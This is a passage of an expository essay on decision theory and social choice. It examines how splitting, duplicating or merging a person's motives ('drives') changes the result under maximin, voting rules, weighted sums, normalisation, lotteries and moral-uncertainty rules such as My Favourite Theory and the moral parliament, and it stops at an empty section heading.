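The tie between (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10) is hard to accept, since the second option is ten points better for B and no worse for any other drive. Gustafsson generalizes this problem into an impossibility theorem. No rule can be duplicate-proof, treat drives alike, rank options transitively and independently of the menu, and satisfy *strong dominance*, which requires an option to rank higher whenever it is better for some drive and worse for none. The next table shows which of these conditions each rule violates.

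| Rule | Condition it violates |
|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | Duplicate-proofness |
| Leximin | Duplicate-proofness |
| Maximin | Strong dominance |
| Hurwicz's rule | Strong dominance |
| Minimax regret | Strong dominance and independence of the menu |
| Protective criterion (a refinement of maximin) | Transitivity |

*Leximin* is the usual repair for maximin. It compares the lowest utilities first, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on. This restores strong dominance, but duplicating a drive can now change the result. Suppose option x gives drives A and B utilities of 1 and 3, and option y gives them 4 and 1. Both have a lowest utility of 1, so leximin compares 3 with 4 and picks y. If the modeller lists B twice, x gives 1, 3, 3 and y gives 4, 1, 1. The second-lowest utility is now 3 for x and 1 for y, so leximin picks x.

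Duplicating a drive can change how leximin ranks two options only when their lowest utilities tie. Maskin shows that leximin meets a weaker form of column duplication, which applies only when no utility of one option equals any utility of another. In that case the lowest utilities always differ, so they alone decide the ranking. But whole numbers on a ten-point scale produce many ties. On Nadia's table, "Work" and "Stay in" both have a lowest utility of 0, and leximin ranks "Stay in" second, behind "Friends". Duplicating Achievement moves "Work" up to second place.

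The standard complaint against Laplace's rule is that it depends on how the chooser divides up the states. Gustafsson concludes that this complaint would rule out every plausible rule, because they all have the same fault. That conclusion treats strong dominance as indisputable, but Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008) dispute it in *Characterizing cautious choice*. They distinguish looking for the best option from avoiding disaster, and two options may have the same worst case even though one is better in other respects.

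This defence is weak for a person's drives. If Nadia can see the same friends at lunch instead of in the evening, and this raises Rest's score from 5 to 9 without changing the other drives' scores, nobody would call the two plans equally good. A modeller can easily fix this by discarding every dominated option before applying maximin. The procedure is duplicate-proof and never picks an option that plain maximin would have rejected. Adding a third option that dominates one of two tied options may break their tie, but this dependence on the menu is much milder than that of minimax regret.

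Gustafsson also suggests a rule for dividing up the states, which counts two states as distinct only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. Two outcomes are different unless rationality requires indifference between them. The equivalent rule for drives would list two separately only if some possible option satisfies them differently. He concedes that his proposal would probably make the number of states explode. The same would happen with drives, because somebody can nearly always imagine an option that satisfies Achievement slightly more than Recognition.

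### Voters with several ballots

Maximin and related rules need utilities that the modeller can compare across drives. A modeller who has only rankings faces the same problem as someone running an online poll in which one person can vote from several accounts.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, call a rule *false-name-proof* if no voter can gain by casting extra copies of their ballot. A rule satisfies *participation* if no voter can do better by not voting. A rule that meets both conditions is duplicate-proof. If a voter has a copy with the same ranking, false-name-proofness means that the voter likes the result without the copy at least as much as the result with it. Participation means that the copy likes the result with its own vote at least as much as the result without it. Since they share the same ranking and it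 has no ties, the two results must be the same.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti then prove that no rule that always names a single winner can meet both conditions and be *neutral*, meaning that it treats all options alike. The two conditions also force the rule to treat all voters alike. Suppose a person has only two drives and two options, and one drive prefers Work to Friends while the other prefers Friends to Work. A rule that treats both the drives and the options alike has no basis for naming either option the winner.

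Letting rules choose by chance removes that obstacle. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) worked out which neutral rules of this kind satisfy participation and a stronger form of false-name-proofness, which also covers extra ballots that differ from the voter's first. With two options, the most responsive of these rules picks the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a fair coin if any voters disagree. With more options, it draws two at random and does the same with that pair. The other rules mix this one with a random draw from all the options that ignores the votes.

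Nadia's drives disagree about every pair of options, so Conitzer's rule gives each option a one in three chance, and copying drives doesn't change that. Even if all her drives ranked Friends first, Friends would win only if it was in the pair drawn, which happens two times in three, or one time in five with ten options. *False-name-proof and strategy-proof voting rules* mentions a common view that these lotteries respond very little to what voters prefer.

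Conitzer's stronger condition accounts for much of this. Bonifacio and Fioravanti point out that any rule is false-name-proof in their weaker sense if it considers only which rankings appear on the ballots, not how often each appears. One example is a majority vote that counts each distinct ranking once. This rule would drop Recognition because it ranks Nadia's options exactly as Achievement does, but Recognition would keep a full vote if it put Stay in above Friends. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, instead study rules for settings where each extra vote costs something. A modeller might imitate this cost by requiring separate evidence for each drive before adding it to the list.

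More is possible when Nadia chooses a set of activities instead of a single option. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe two rules that meet both of their conditions. One includes an activity if at least one drive wants it, and the other includes it only if every drive does. Both work as long as each drive's preferences are *separable*, meaning that adding an activity the drive likes improves the day whatever else is in it. Rest's preferences wouldn't be separable if it wanted either a film or a swim but not both. If drives can have any preferences over sets, no rule that depends only on each drive's favourite set, treats activities alike and can choose any set meets both conditions.

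These two rules resemble the ones Arrow and Hurwicz found. If each drive gets a utility of 1 from an activity it wants and 0 otherwise, the highest utility shows whether any drive wants the activity, and the lowest shows whether they all do.

### Committees that need unanimous consent

A committee that changes course only when no member objects is duplicate-proof, because a copy vetoes exactly what the original vetoes. *Why Not Subagents?*, an online post, revisits an argument that one of its authors made four years earlier. He had noticed that a market of traders, each maximising their own utility, can avoid wasting anything even though the market as a whole has no utility function. When the traders disagree, the market stays as it is. He concluded that a committee of subagents with vetoes could represent any system that behaves this way.

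In the post's example, John and David share a pizza. When somebody offers them another pizza at random, they swap only if both prefer it. Three of the toppings have these utilities.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and another diner both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but at least one of them vetoes any swap to or from anchovy. No utility function can represent their joint preferences, because if the lack of a preference meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom. Pepperoni and mushroom would then have equal utility, which contradicts the diners' shared preference for pepperoni. Adding a third diner with John's tastes would not change which swaps the group accepts, so an observer who saw only the swaps could not tell how many diners there were.

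Nadia's drives block every change to her plan. If she had planned to stay in, Rest would veto seeing friends and Company would veto going to work. If she had planned to see friends or go to work, any change would also make some drive worse off. So she spends Saturday doing whatever she had already planned, and adding copies of her drives doesn't change that.

The post's main purpose is to withdraw the earlier argument. John could agree to stop vetoing swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David could agree to stop vetoing swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. With the right probability for each concession, they end up with anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which suits both. According to the post, members of such a committee will keep making deals like this until the group behaves like a single agent with one utility function. The post offers this as an intuitive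 sketch, which assumes that both diners expect the same offers, and that they ignore the future when they swap but plan ahead when they make the deal.

If the sketch is right, the protection against copies may not last. The committee was duplicate-proof because of the veto, but drives that trade their vetoes away have to bargain over how to divide the gains. A drive with two seats on the committee might then get more than a drive with one.

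### What these rules cost

The next table applies the four changes of division to Nadia's Saturday. Hurwicz's rule uses α = 1/2, and the committee starts from a plan to stay in.

| Division | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three drives | Friends | Friends | Friends | Stay in |
| Exact duplicate of Achievement | Friends | Friends | Friends | Stay in |
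| Near-duplicate (Recognition) | Friends | Friends | Friends | Stay in |
| Component split (Money, Mastery) | Three-way tie | Friends and Stay in tie | Friends | Stay in |
| Merger of Company and Rest, adding | Friends | Friends | Friends | Friends |
| Merger of Company and Rest, averaging | Friends | Work | Work | Friends |

Rules that ignore copies of a drive also ignore how many separate drives share a preference. Suppose Nadia could have a working lunch with friends in her trade, which gives Achievement 9, Company 9 and Rest 1. The lunch beats Friends by 19 to 17 under the equal sum. Friends wins under maximin, because the lunch's lowest score is Rest's 1 and Friends' lowest is Achievement's 2. Friends also wins under Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret. It would still win under all three rules if Nadia had twenty more drives that each got 9 from the lunch and 5 from Friends. If the list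 of drives is arbitrary, the modeller loses nothing by ignoring such a majority, but if the twenty are separate concerns of hers, their agreement is a good reason to have the lunch.

Near-duplicates do little harm under maximin. If a new drive's utilities are all within one point of an existing drive's, no option's lowest utility can fall by more than one point, so an option that leads by more than one stays ahead. Friends leads by 2 in Nadia's table, so adding Recognition changes nothing. Under unanimity, however, a tiny difference can change the result. Suppose Nadia has planned to work at the office and considers a café instead. Achievement stays at 10, Company rises from 0 to 2 and Rest rises from 1 to 2. No drive's utility falls, so unanimity allows the move. Adding Recognition blocks it, because Recognition would fall from 9 to 8.5 at the café, where fewer colleagues would see her.

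Merging drives has the opposite effect on a committee, because it can remove a veto. Rest alone vetoes the change from Stay in to Friends. If Company and Rest are merged into a single drive, Leisure, that drive gains from the change and does not veto it.

A component split can create a new worst-off drive. Achievement gets 2 from Friends, but Money gets nothing, so the lowest utility for Friends falls to 0 and it no longer leads under maximin. Even a split into identical parts can change the result if the parts keep their smaller utilities. In the choice between the party and the walk, dividing Rest into four equal parts gives each part 0.5 from the party and 1.75 from the walk. The party's lowest utility drops from 2 to 0.5 while the walk's stays at 1, so maximin switches to the walk. Splitting a drive can therefore change maximin's choice, although copying one doesn't, and the reverse is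 true of the equal sum.

If neither splitting a drive nor deleting a duplicate changed a rule's result, the rule would have to ignore how strong a drive is compared with the others. Suppose the modeller splits Nadia's drive Rest into two identical drives, each with half the original utilities. By assumption, the result stays the same. It also stays the same when the modeller deletes one of the two, since they are duplicates. This leaves Rest with half its original utilities, so the rule gives the same result when Rest matters half as much to Nadia.

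## Weighted sums, lotteries and following the heaviest drive

A modeller who wants to account for how strong each drive is can keep counting drives and correct their weights whenever drives are split or merged. For a sum of utilities, an exact condition determines when this correction works.

### When a weighted sum survives a split

Give each drive a weight, and let an option's total be the sum of its utilities, each multiplied by the weight of the drive. Now replace one drive, with weight w and utility u, by parts with weights w₁, w₂ and so on and utilities u₁, u₂ and so on. The total of each option changes by

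d = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … − w·u.

If d is the same for every option, all the totals rise or fall together and no comparison changes. If d is larger for one option than for another, the split helps the first against the second. Some set of other drives would have put the second option ahead by less than that amount, and with those drives the split reverses the order. So a weighted sum survives a split, whatever the other drives want, exactly when

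w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … = w·u + a constant.

When the condition fails, the choice may still stay the same because the winner had a large enough lead.

Exact duplicates all have the utility u, so the condition requires their weights to add up to w. Weights that do this are *additive*. Suppose Achievement has a weight of 1 and the modeller lists it twice, as "achievement" and "success". Nadia's totals stay at 11, 17 and 13 whether the two weights are 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1.

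In a component split, by contrast, each part must keep the full weight of the whole, because the utilities of Money (6, 0, 0) and Mastery (4, 2, 0) already add up to Achievement's (10, 2, 0). Suppose Achievement has a weight of 2, and Nadia goes to work because it scores 21 points against 19 for seeing her friends. If the modeller gives Money and Mastery a weight of 1 each, the totals drop to 11, 17 and 13, and she sees her friends instead. The weights still add up to 2, but the modeller has divided Achievement twice, once in the utilities and once in the weights. The modeller can't tell from the names of the new drives alone whether to divide the weight.

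With a near-duplicate, additive weights satisfy the condition only roughly. If Achievement and Recognition, whose utilities are (9, 2, 1), each get a weight of 0.5, the totals become 10.5, 17 and 13.5, and Friends' lead over Stay in shrinks from 4 to 3.5. Each of Recognition's utilities is within one point of Achievement's, and Recognition has half the weight, so each total changes by at most half a point and the gap between any two options by at most one point.

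The condition also applies in reverse to mergers. When a modeller merges Company and Rest into Leisure and averages their utilities, Nadia goes to work only because Leisure has a weight of 1. With a weight of 2, the averaged utilities (0.5, 7.5, 6.5) contribute 1, 15 and 13, the same as the two drives together did before the merger.

The modeller can split a drive into any parts that add up to it without changing the sum, even if the parts conflict. For example, achievement could be split into a love of applause (10, 12, 0), which counts in favour of an evening with friends, and a dislike of small talk (0, −10, 0), which counts against it.

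### Harsanyi's theorem

The usual argument for a weighted sum comes from a 1955 paper by the economist John Harsanyi about individuals and society. Restated for drives, it assumes that every drive, and the person as a whole, ranks lotteries over the options by expected utility, and that whenever all the drives are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the person. The person's utility must then be a weighted sum of the drives' utilities, plus a constant. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's own proof contains a mistake, which later writers repaired in several ways.

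The idea of the proof is to list the expected utility that each lottery gives each drive. Every drive is indifferent between two lotteries with the same list, so the person's utility can depend only on the list. Mixing two lotteries half and half averages both their lists and the person's utilities for them. A function that preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum of the list's entries plus a constant.

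Adding an exact duplicate of a drive doesn't change what the second assumption requires, because a second copy of Achievement is indifferent whenever the first is. A component split weakens the assumption, because the person now has to be indifferent only if Money and Mastery both are. A person who cares twice as much about Money as about Mastery fits the longer list but may not fit the shorter one. However, the theorem takes the person's overall preferences as given, and a modeller trying to work those out needs the weights first.

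The theorem also doesn't always determine the weights. *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* shows that they are unique, apart from a common factor, under a condition called *independent prospects*: for every individual, there are two lotteries between which that individual has a preference while everyone else is indifferent. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) gets the same result by requiring that no utility function be a weighted combination of the others, ignoring additive constants.

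Identical drives fail both tests. If Achievement and Success have the same utilities, no lottery affects one without affecting the other, and only their total weight affects the aggregate. Any split of that weight between them describes the person equally well.

Nadia's original drives fail too, although they differ from one another. With weights of 39 for Achievement, 16 for Company and 38 for Rest, each of her options totals exactly 428, so adding these weights to any others changes no comparison between options. For example, weights of 40, 17 and 39 give totals of 439, 445 and 441, with the same gaps between options as the equal sum. Utilities over three options, ignoring constants, have only two independent dimensions, so lotteries over three options can fix the relative weights of at most two drives. Each further drive, including one created by splitting another, needs at least one more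 option.

### What normalisation does to a split

Doubling a drive's utilities and halving its weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged, and *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) points out that the weights can be absorbed into the utilities. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until the modeller has put the drives on a common scale. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes this point about Harsanyi's theorem, which cannot guarantee equal weights unless the size of each utility has meaning.

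*Normalisation* puts every drive's utilities on a common scale by giving them the same range or spread. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) compare several methods in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. *Range normalisation* gives every drive the same difference in utility between its best and worst options. *Variance normalisation*, which they favour, gives every drive the same variance, a measure of how far its utilities lie from their average.

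Suppose the modeller splits Achievement and then rescales each part to run from 0 to 10. Money becomes (10, 0, 0) and Mastery becomes (10, 5, 0). Nadia's totals change from 11, 17 and 13 to 21, 20 and 13, so she now goes to work, although nothing about her has changed. The condition fails because the rescaled parts add up to (20, 5, 0), which isn't Achievement's (10, 2, 0) plus a constant.

The next table gives the totals after normalising every drive, including Rest, whose utilities run only from 1 to 10. Totals are in the order Work, Friends, Stay in. Under variance normalisation, each drive's utilities have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

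| Division | Range totals | Chosen | Variance totals | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three drives | 10.0, 16.4, 13.0 | Friends | −0.82, 0.80, 0.02 | Friends |
| Exact duplicate of Achievement | 20.0, 18.4, 13.0 | Work | 0.57, 0.34, −0.90 | Work |
| Near-duplicate (Recognition) | 20.0, 17.7, 13.0 | Work | 0.58, 0.24, −0.82 | Work |
| Component split (Money, Mastery) | 20.0, 19.4, 13.0 | Work | 0.43, 0.55, −0.98 | Friends |
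| Merger of Company and Rest | 10.0, 12.0, 8.6 | Friends | −0.01, 0.40, −0.39 | Friends |

Friends still wins after the component split under variance normalisation, but this is mostly luck. Its lead over Work falls from 1.62 to 0.13, and dividing Money into equal halves would put Work ahead, because each half would get the full variance. The merger has one row because normalising removes the difference between adding and averaging.

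The result depends on whether the modeller normalises Achievement before or after splitting it. If the modeller normalises first, the parts keep their smaller utilities and the condition holds, but if the modeller splits first, each part gets a full scale of its own. Normalising first protects only against later splits. A colleague who began with Money and Mastery and normalised those would get different totals, even though neither modeller had made an error.

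The modeller can correct for this by adjusting the weights. With both parts stretched to ten points, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give back Achievement's utilities exactly. These weights are the original ranges, 6 and 4, divided by ten, so they reverse the normalisation. They add up to 1 only because Money and Mastery have the same best option and the same worst option. Suppose the modeller splits Rest (1, 5, 10) into Sleep (1, 0, 7) and Fun (0, 5, 3), which differ on both. Rest has a range of 9, but the parts have ranges of 7 and 5, so the weights that restore Rest add up to 1.2, whereas Rest alone would need a weight of 0.9.

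Variance normalisation causes a similar problem when drives merge. If *n* drives have the same variance and every pair has the correlation ρ, the variance of their average is ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n* times that of a single drive. For exact duplicates, ρ is 1 and the average needs no rescaling. Company and Rest have a correlation of only 0.23 across Nadia's options, so the average of their normalised utilities has 62% of the variance of either one. Normalising it again makes the merged drive about 27% stronger than the two were together, even if its weight is just the sum of theirs. Merging near-duplicates, with correlations close to 1, changes their strength much less than merging drives that favour different options.

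Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the methods by a principle of "equal say", under which moral theories that a person finds equally believable should have equal influence on the person's decisions. They show that variance normalisation follows from two different formal versions of this principle. But when every entry gets equal say, a component split distorts the result, because the two new entries each get as much say as the original did. They also prefer to measure each theory's spread over all the decisions the person might face, instead of within one decision. This avoids some inconsistencies between choices, but Money and Mastery would still each get as much spread as Achievement had.

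Variance normalisation is also sensitive to copied options. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on earlier work with the same three researchers, notes that adding a copy of an existing option changes the variance but not the range. In Nadia's table after the component split, listing her evening with friends twice, once for each of two restaurants, changes the winner under variance normalisation from Friends to Work. The post treats every option as equally likely in this calculation. If the two restaurants instead share the probability of the original evening, the variance stays the same, much as additive weights cancel the effect of duplicating a drive. The post also notes that merging two possible states of the world that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the ink on a proposal, changes the variance but not the range.

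### Drawing a drive by lot

Weights can also serve as probabilities. A lottery picks one drive with a probability equal to its share of the total weight, and the person chooses that drive's favourite option. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* studies a general version, in which each agent's choices are already random and the planner takes a weighted average of the agents' choice probabilities.

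A split leaves the lottery's odds unchanged under the same form of condition as before, with choice probabilities in place of utilities. For each option, the parts' weights multiplied by their probabilities of choosing it must add up to the whole's weight multiplied by its probability of choosing it. Exact duplicates whose weights add up to the original's always meet this condition, because they have the same favourite as the original. If Achievement has a one in three chance of being drawn and its two copies have a one in six chance each, Work remains as likely as before. If each copy had Achievement's full weight, the chance of Work would rise to one in two.

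A component split can change the lottery's result, because parts whose utilities add up to a drive's utilities need not share its favourite. Suppose Rest, which favours Stay in, is split into Sleep, which also favours Stay in, and Fun, which favours Friends. If each part takes half of Rest's one in three chance, the chance of Friends rises to one in two and the chance of Stay in falls to one in six.

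Merging drives can give a chance to an option that previously had none. The working lunch, with utilities of 9, 9 and 1, beats Friends under the equal sum, but no drive ranks it first, so the lottery never picks it. If the modeller merges Achievement and Company by adding their utilities, the merged drive gets 18 from the lunch, 12 from Friends and 10 from Work, and the lottery now picks the lunch with probability 2/3.

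A lottery also ignores how much each drive has at stake. Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* describes someone who gives 40% weight to a view on which eating factory-farmed meat is a serious wrong, and 60% to a view on which it is merely permitted. Under a lottery, this person would eat the meat six times in ten, which would be a serious wrong on the first view and bring hardly any gain on the second.

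### Following the heaviest drive

A simpler rule is to follow the heaviest drive. If Achievement has 60% of the weight and Rest has 40%, Nadia goes to work. If the modeller divides Achievement into two drives of 30% each, Rest is the heaviest and she stays in. Dividing the weight between duplicates protects a weighted sum, but it causes this rule to fail. Letting both copies keep 60% would prevent the failure, but the weights would no longer be shares of one total.

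In the next table, Achievement, Company and Rest have weights of 40, 25 and 35. In a component split, each part keeps the original drive's full weight under the weighted sum, while the parts share that weight equally under the other rules.

| Division | Weighted sum | Lottery: Work, Friends, Stay in | Heaviest drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three drives | Friends | 40%, 25%, 35% | Work |
| Exact duplicate of Achievement, sharing its weight | Friends | 40%, 25%, 35% | Stay in |
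| Near-duplicate (Recognition), sharing its weight | Friends | 40%, 25%, 35% | Stay in |
| Achievement split into Money and Mastery | Friends | 40%, 25%, 35% | Stay in |
| Rest split into Sleep and Fun | Friends | 40%, 42.5%, 17.5% | Work |
| Merger of Company and Rest, adding both | Friends | 40%, 60%, 0% | Friends |

In the last row, the weighted sum uses a merged drive with weight 1 and utilities 0.25 × Company + 0.35 × Rest, which satisfies the condition. For the other two rules, the merged drive's utilities are the plain sum of the two drives' utilities, which is highest for Friends. With the weighted utilities, Friends and Stay in would tie as the merged drive's favourite.

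Philosophers have debated this weakness at length in work on *moral uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. There, theories take the place of drives, and a person's degree of belief in a theory, called a *credence*, takes the place of a drive's weight. *My Favourite Theory* is the rule that a person should do what the theory with the highest credence permits.

In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) imagine Sophie, who can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which permits the killing, and 40% in a theory that forbids it. Under My Favourite Theory, she should act on the theory she has most credence in, so she should kill. She then learns that her utilitarianism covers two slightly different theories, and she has 30% credence in each. The theory that forbids the killing now has her highest credence,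 so under My Favourite Theory she should not kill, although her opinion of the killing hasn't changed. MacAskill and Ord call this the problem of theory-individuation.

In 2014, Gustafsson and Torpman proposed fixing the list by counting two theories as versions of the same one if and only if the person is certain never to face a situation in which they prescribe different things. If Sophie is certain of this about her two utilitarianisms, they count as one theory with a combined 60%. The same test would combine the drives "achievement" and "success" if Nadia were certain that they would never favour different options.

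MacAskill and Ord object that this test divides theories so finely that any real person would have a tiny credence in each. In their example, Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit distributed unequally and a slightly smaller one shared equally. She has 2% credence in utilitarianism, which favours the larger total, and 98% in *prioritarianism*, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. She doesn't know how much extra weight to give, so she divides the 98% equally among 98 versions of prioritarianism. They all favour the equal distribution here and disagree only in a few rare cases. Under Gustafsson and Torpman's test, they count as 98 theories with 1% each, so Tracy must follow utilitarianism.

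A similar case with drives is a person who cares about 98 friends, each with a weight of 1, and about crosswords, with a weight of 2. If this person is invited to a party with all the friends and follows the heaviest drive, they will stay home and do a crossword.

### Gustafsson's reply and his second thoughts

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, doesn't think the example works. He argues that it must rely on one of two ideas. One is that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right, a rule known as *My Favourite Option*. The other is that the versions of prioritarianism belong together as a unit, in which case there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it.

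Under My Favourite Option, a person's preferences can run in a circle, as the colleagues' votes on their outing did, because theories that together hold most of the credence can favour each swap. A person who pays a little for each swap can then end up with the option they started with and less money. Gustafsson adds that a weaker principle, under which a theory with a minuscule credence should never decide the matter, leads to the same kind of cycle, though less often.

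A defender of the example could say that the prioritarianisms belong together for this choice only. This is quite natural with drives, since the 98 friendships all favour going to the party but differ on whom to talk to there. But grouping theories or drives by what they favour in the present choice is just My Favourite Option, so Gustafsson's dilemma holds. Without that grouping, the person still spends the evening on the crossword, and many people will find that harder to accept than the possibility of a cycle.

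In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) answer an earlier, unpublished version of his argument, in which he claimed that they relied on a ban on acts that are almost certainly wrong. They deny this because such a ban conflicts with their own view, on which a theory with a small credence can decide the matter if the stakes are high enough according to that theory. They also consider a coarser version of My Favourite Theory, based on a suggestion by Christian Tarsney. It groups theories whose values are comparable, picks the group with the most credence, and weighs up the theories within it. But if none of Tracy's theories are comparable, each forms its own group, and the coarser version still follows utilitarianism, which has a credence of 2%.

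Gustafsson now rejects My Favourite Theory, but for a reason unrelated to individuation. Suppose a person is evenly split between two theories and is about to read an argument that will raise the credence of one of them to 60%. If the argument favours the first theory, the person will choose between a safe option worth 4 by both theories and a risky option worth 5 by the first and 1 by the second. If it favours the second theory, the safe option is the same, but the risky option is worth 1 by the first theory and 5 by the second. My Favourite Theory picks the risky option in both cases.

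If the first theory is true, the argument has a 60% chance of favouring it, so always taking the risky option has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The second theory gives the same figure by symmetry. Always taking the safe option is worth 4 under either theory. My Favourite Theory therefore leads to a plan that is worse than another available plan according to every theory the person finds credible. The result holds for any shift in credence of less than 25 points.

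Following the heavier drive can also leave both drives less satisfied than a compromise would when two drives take turns at being heavier. Suppose each drive scores 5 on the days it is heavier and 1 on the days the other is. If each is heavier half the time, both average 3, even though a compromise could have given both 4 every day.

Gustafsson extends the argument to My Favourite Option and to variance normalisation. When a modeller normalises within each decision and there are only two options, every theory ends up with the same gap between them. The theory with more credence then determines the choice, as it does under My Favourite Theory, so the same argument applies.

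### Expected choiceworthiness and the moral parliament

MacAskill and Ord prefer to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a theory. The rule multiplies this by the credence in that theory and adds up the results across theories. Splitting Sophie's 60% credence into 30% and 30% doesn't change this sum if both versions of the theory value the options as the original did, because the two parts still total 60%.

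If the versions differ, the original must be their average, weighted by each version's share of the credence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define an option's value under a specific moral claim as the weighted average of its values under the complete theories that include the claim. This definition meets the condition however the claim is divided. The result in Tracy's case is also more sensible. If each prioritarianism favours the equal distribution by one unit, utilitarianism determines the choice only if it favours the larger total by more than 49 units.

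The rule works only if the theories' values are comparable. If they aren't, the modeller must normalise them, and the result then depends on whether the modeller normalises each version of prioritarianism or their average. The difference is small when the versions agree on nearly everything. With a correlation of 0.98 between every pair, normalising the average would make prioritarianism only about 1% stronger. The rule's other well-known fault is that a theory with very little credence can dominate a decision if the stakes are enormous according to that theory.

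In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) avoid comparing stakes by imagining a *moral parliament*, an idea Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to compromise with small groups. The parliament actually adopts the option with the most votes, so an option with little support cannot win by a lucky draw.

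In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. The table gives her credences and the dishes each view permits.

| View | Credence | Permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates counts too | 30% | Linguine |
| The welfare of all animals counts | 10% | Curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine, curry |

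My Favourite Theory picks the pork pie, but switches to the linguine if Kira divides the first view into two versions with 20% each. My Favourite Option picks the linguine, with 50%, either way. Newberry and Ord think a parliament would probably settle on the curry, because no delegate would strongly object to it.

Dividing the first view still leaves forty delegates who want the pork pie. Newberry and Ord make the same point about utilitarianism, whose ninety delegates could equally be nine for each of ten varieties. The division makes no difference because delegates vote as individuals, provided the varieties agree on the choice at hand. If parties bargained as single units, ten small parties might fare differently from one large one.

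The parliament's result therefore stays the same when a drive is split into exact duplicates whose weights add up to the original, but it can change when a drive is split into different components. If the modeller replaces Rest's 34 delegates with 17 for Sleep and 17 for Fun, Fun's delegates will start by favouring an evening with friends, so the negotiations will begin from a different distribution of votes.

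Vote splitting can also affect the final count, as in the colleagues' plurality vote, where the cinema won because two restaurants were on the ballot. Delegates who expected such a vote would have a strong reason to unite behind one restaurant. The parliament's delegates have much less reason to do so because they expect a lottery, in which two restaurants keep their combined chance of winning.

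## Where the weights come from

Listing a drive twice doesn't change the result of a weighted sum, a lottery over drives or a moral parliament, as long as the two copies share the original's weight. A modeller who knew that "achievement" and "success" were one motive could divide the weight by hand, but would probably not have listed both. In practice the modeller weights the list by some general method, and the result stays the same only if that method gives the two entries together the weight that one entry would have received.

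### Equal weights by default

The simplest method is to weight every entry equally. If *k* of the *n* entries belong to one motive, that motive gets *k*/*n* of the total weight, so listing it again under another name raises its share.

The effect can be large on a long list. In Talevich and colleagues' tree of motives, moving from nine clusters to forty-four cuts religion's share from 11% to 2%, while the share of the worldly ambitions in Agency stays between 21% and 25%.

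The modeller could instead divide the weight equally at each branching of a tree. If Achievement, Company and Rest get a third each, and all the names for Achievement share its third, adding more names doesn't change Achievement's total weight. But the result depends on how the modeller draws the tree. If the first branching separates ambition from leisure, and Company and Rest share leisure's half, Achievement gets half the weight and Nadia goes to work.

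The same difficulty affects the *principle of indifference* in probability, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of an experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, uses the example of whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. Someone who thinks of two cases, that it will be or that it won't, gets a probability of 1/2, while someone who treats each of the seven days as a case gets 1/7.

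Most people would say seven is the right number of cases here, because days, unlike drives, have a standard size. A forecaster can also look up past temperatures instead of relying on the principle. For drives, the corresponding evidence is what the person says and does.

### Asking the person

Decision analysts, who help people and organisations choose between options when their goals conflict, have asked people for weights for decades. They usually arrange the goals in a *value tree*, with a few broad objectives at the top and more specific attributes under each. An option's value on each attribute runs from 0 to 1, and the attribute's weight measures how much it matters to go from the worst level to the best. An objective's weight is by definition the sum of its attributes' weights, so splitting an objective into more attributes should not change its weight.

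Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested how dividing three objectives into three, four, five or six attributes changed the weights people gave them. Subjects gave significantly more weight to objectives that were divided into more attributes. This *splitting bias* appeared with several methods of eliciting weights, though it was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options instead of asking about each attribute.

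Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, notes that all the early experiments on the structure of value trees used students, and gives figures from a later experiment with two objectives, one with two attributes and the other with four. The objective with four attributes got an average weight of 0.47 when people weighted the objectives directly, but its attributes added up to 0.64 when people weighted those instead. Equal weights would have given 0.50 and 0.67, so on average the answers were barely distinguishable from those of people with no opinion.

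The averages hide large differences between people. One person in the same group gave the objective a weight of 0.77 as a whole and 0.79 in parts, which is nearly consistent. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) criticises earlier studies for drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages, which tend towards even weights because people with opposite priorities cancel each other out. Still, averaging alone can't produce the gap between 0.47 and 0.64, because if each person's weights had added up correctly, the averages would have too. Some people must have been inconsistent, but the averages don't show how many.

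### Why stated weights fail to add up

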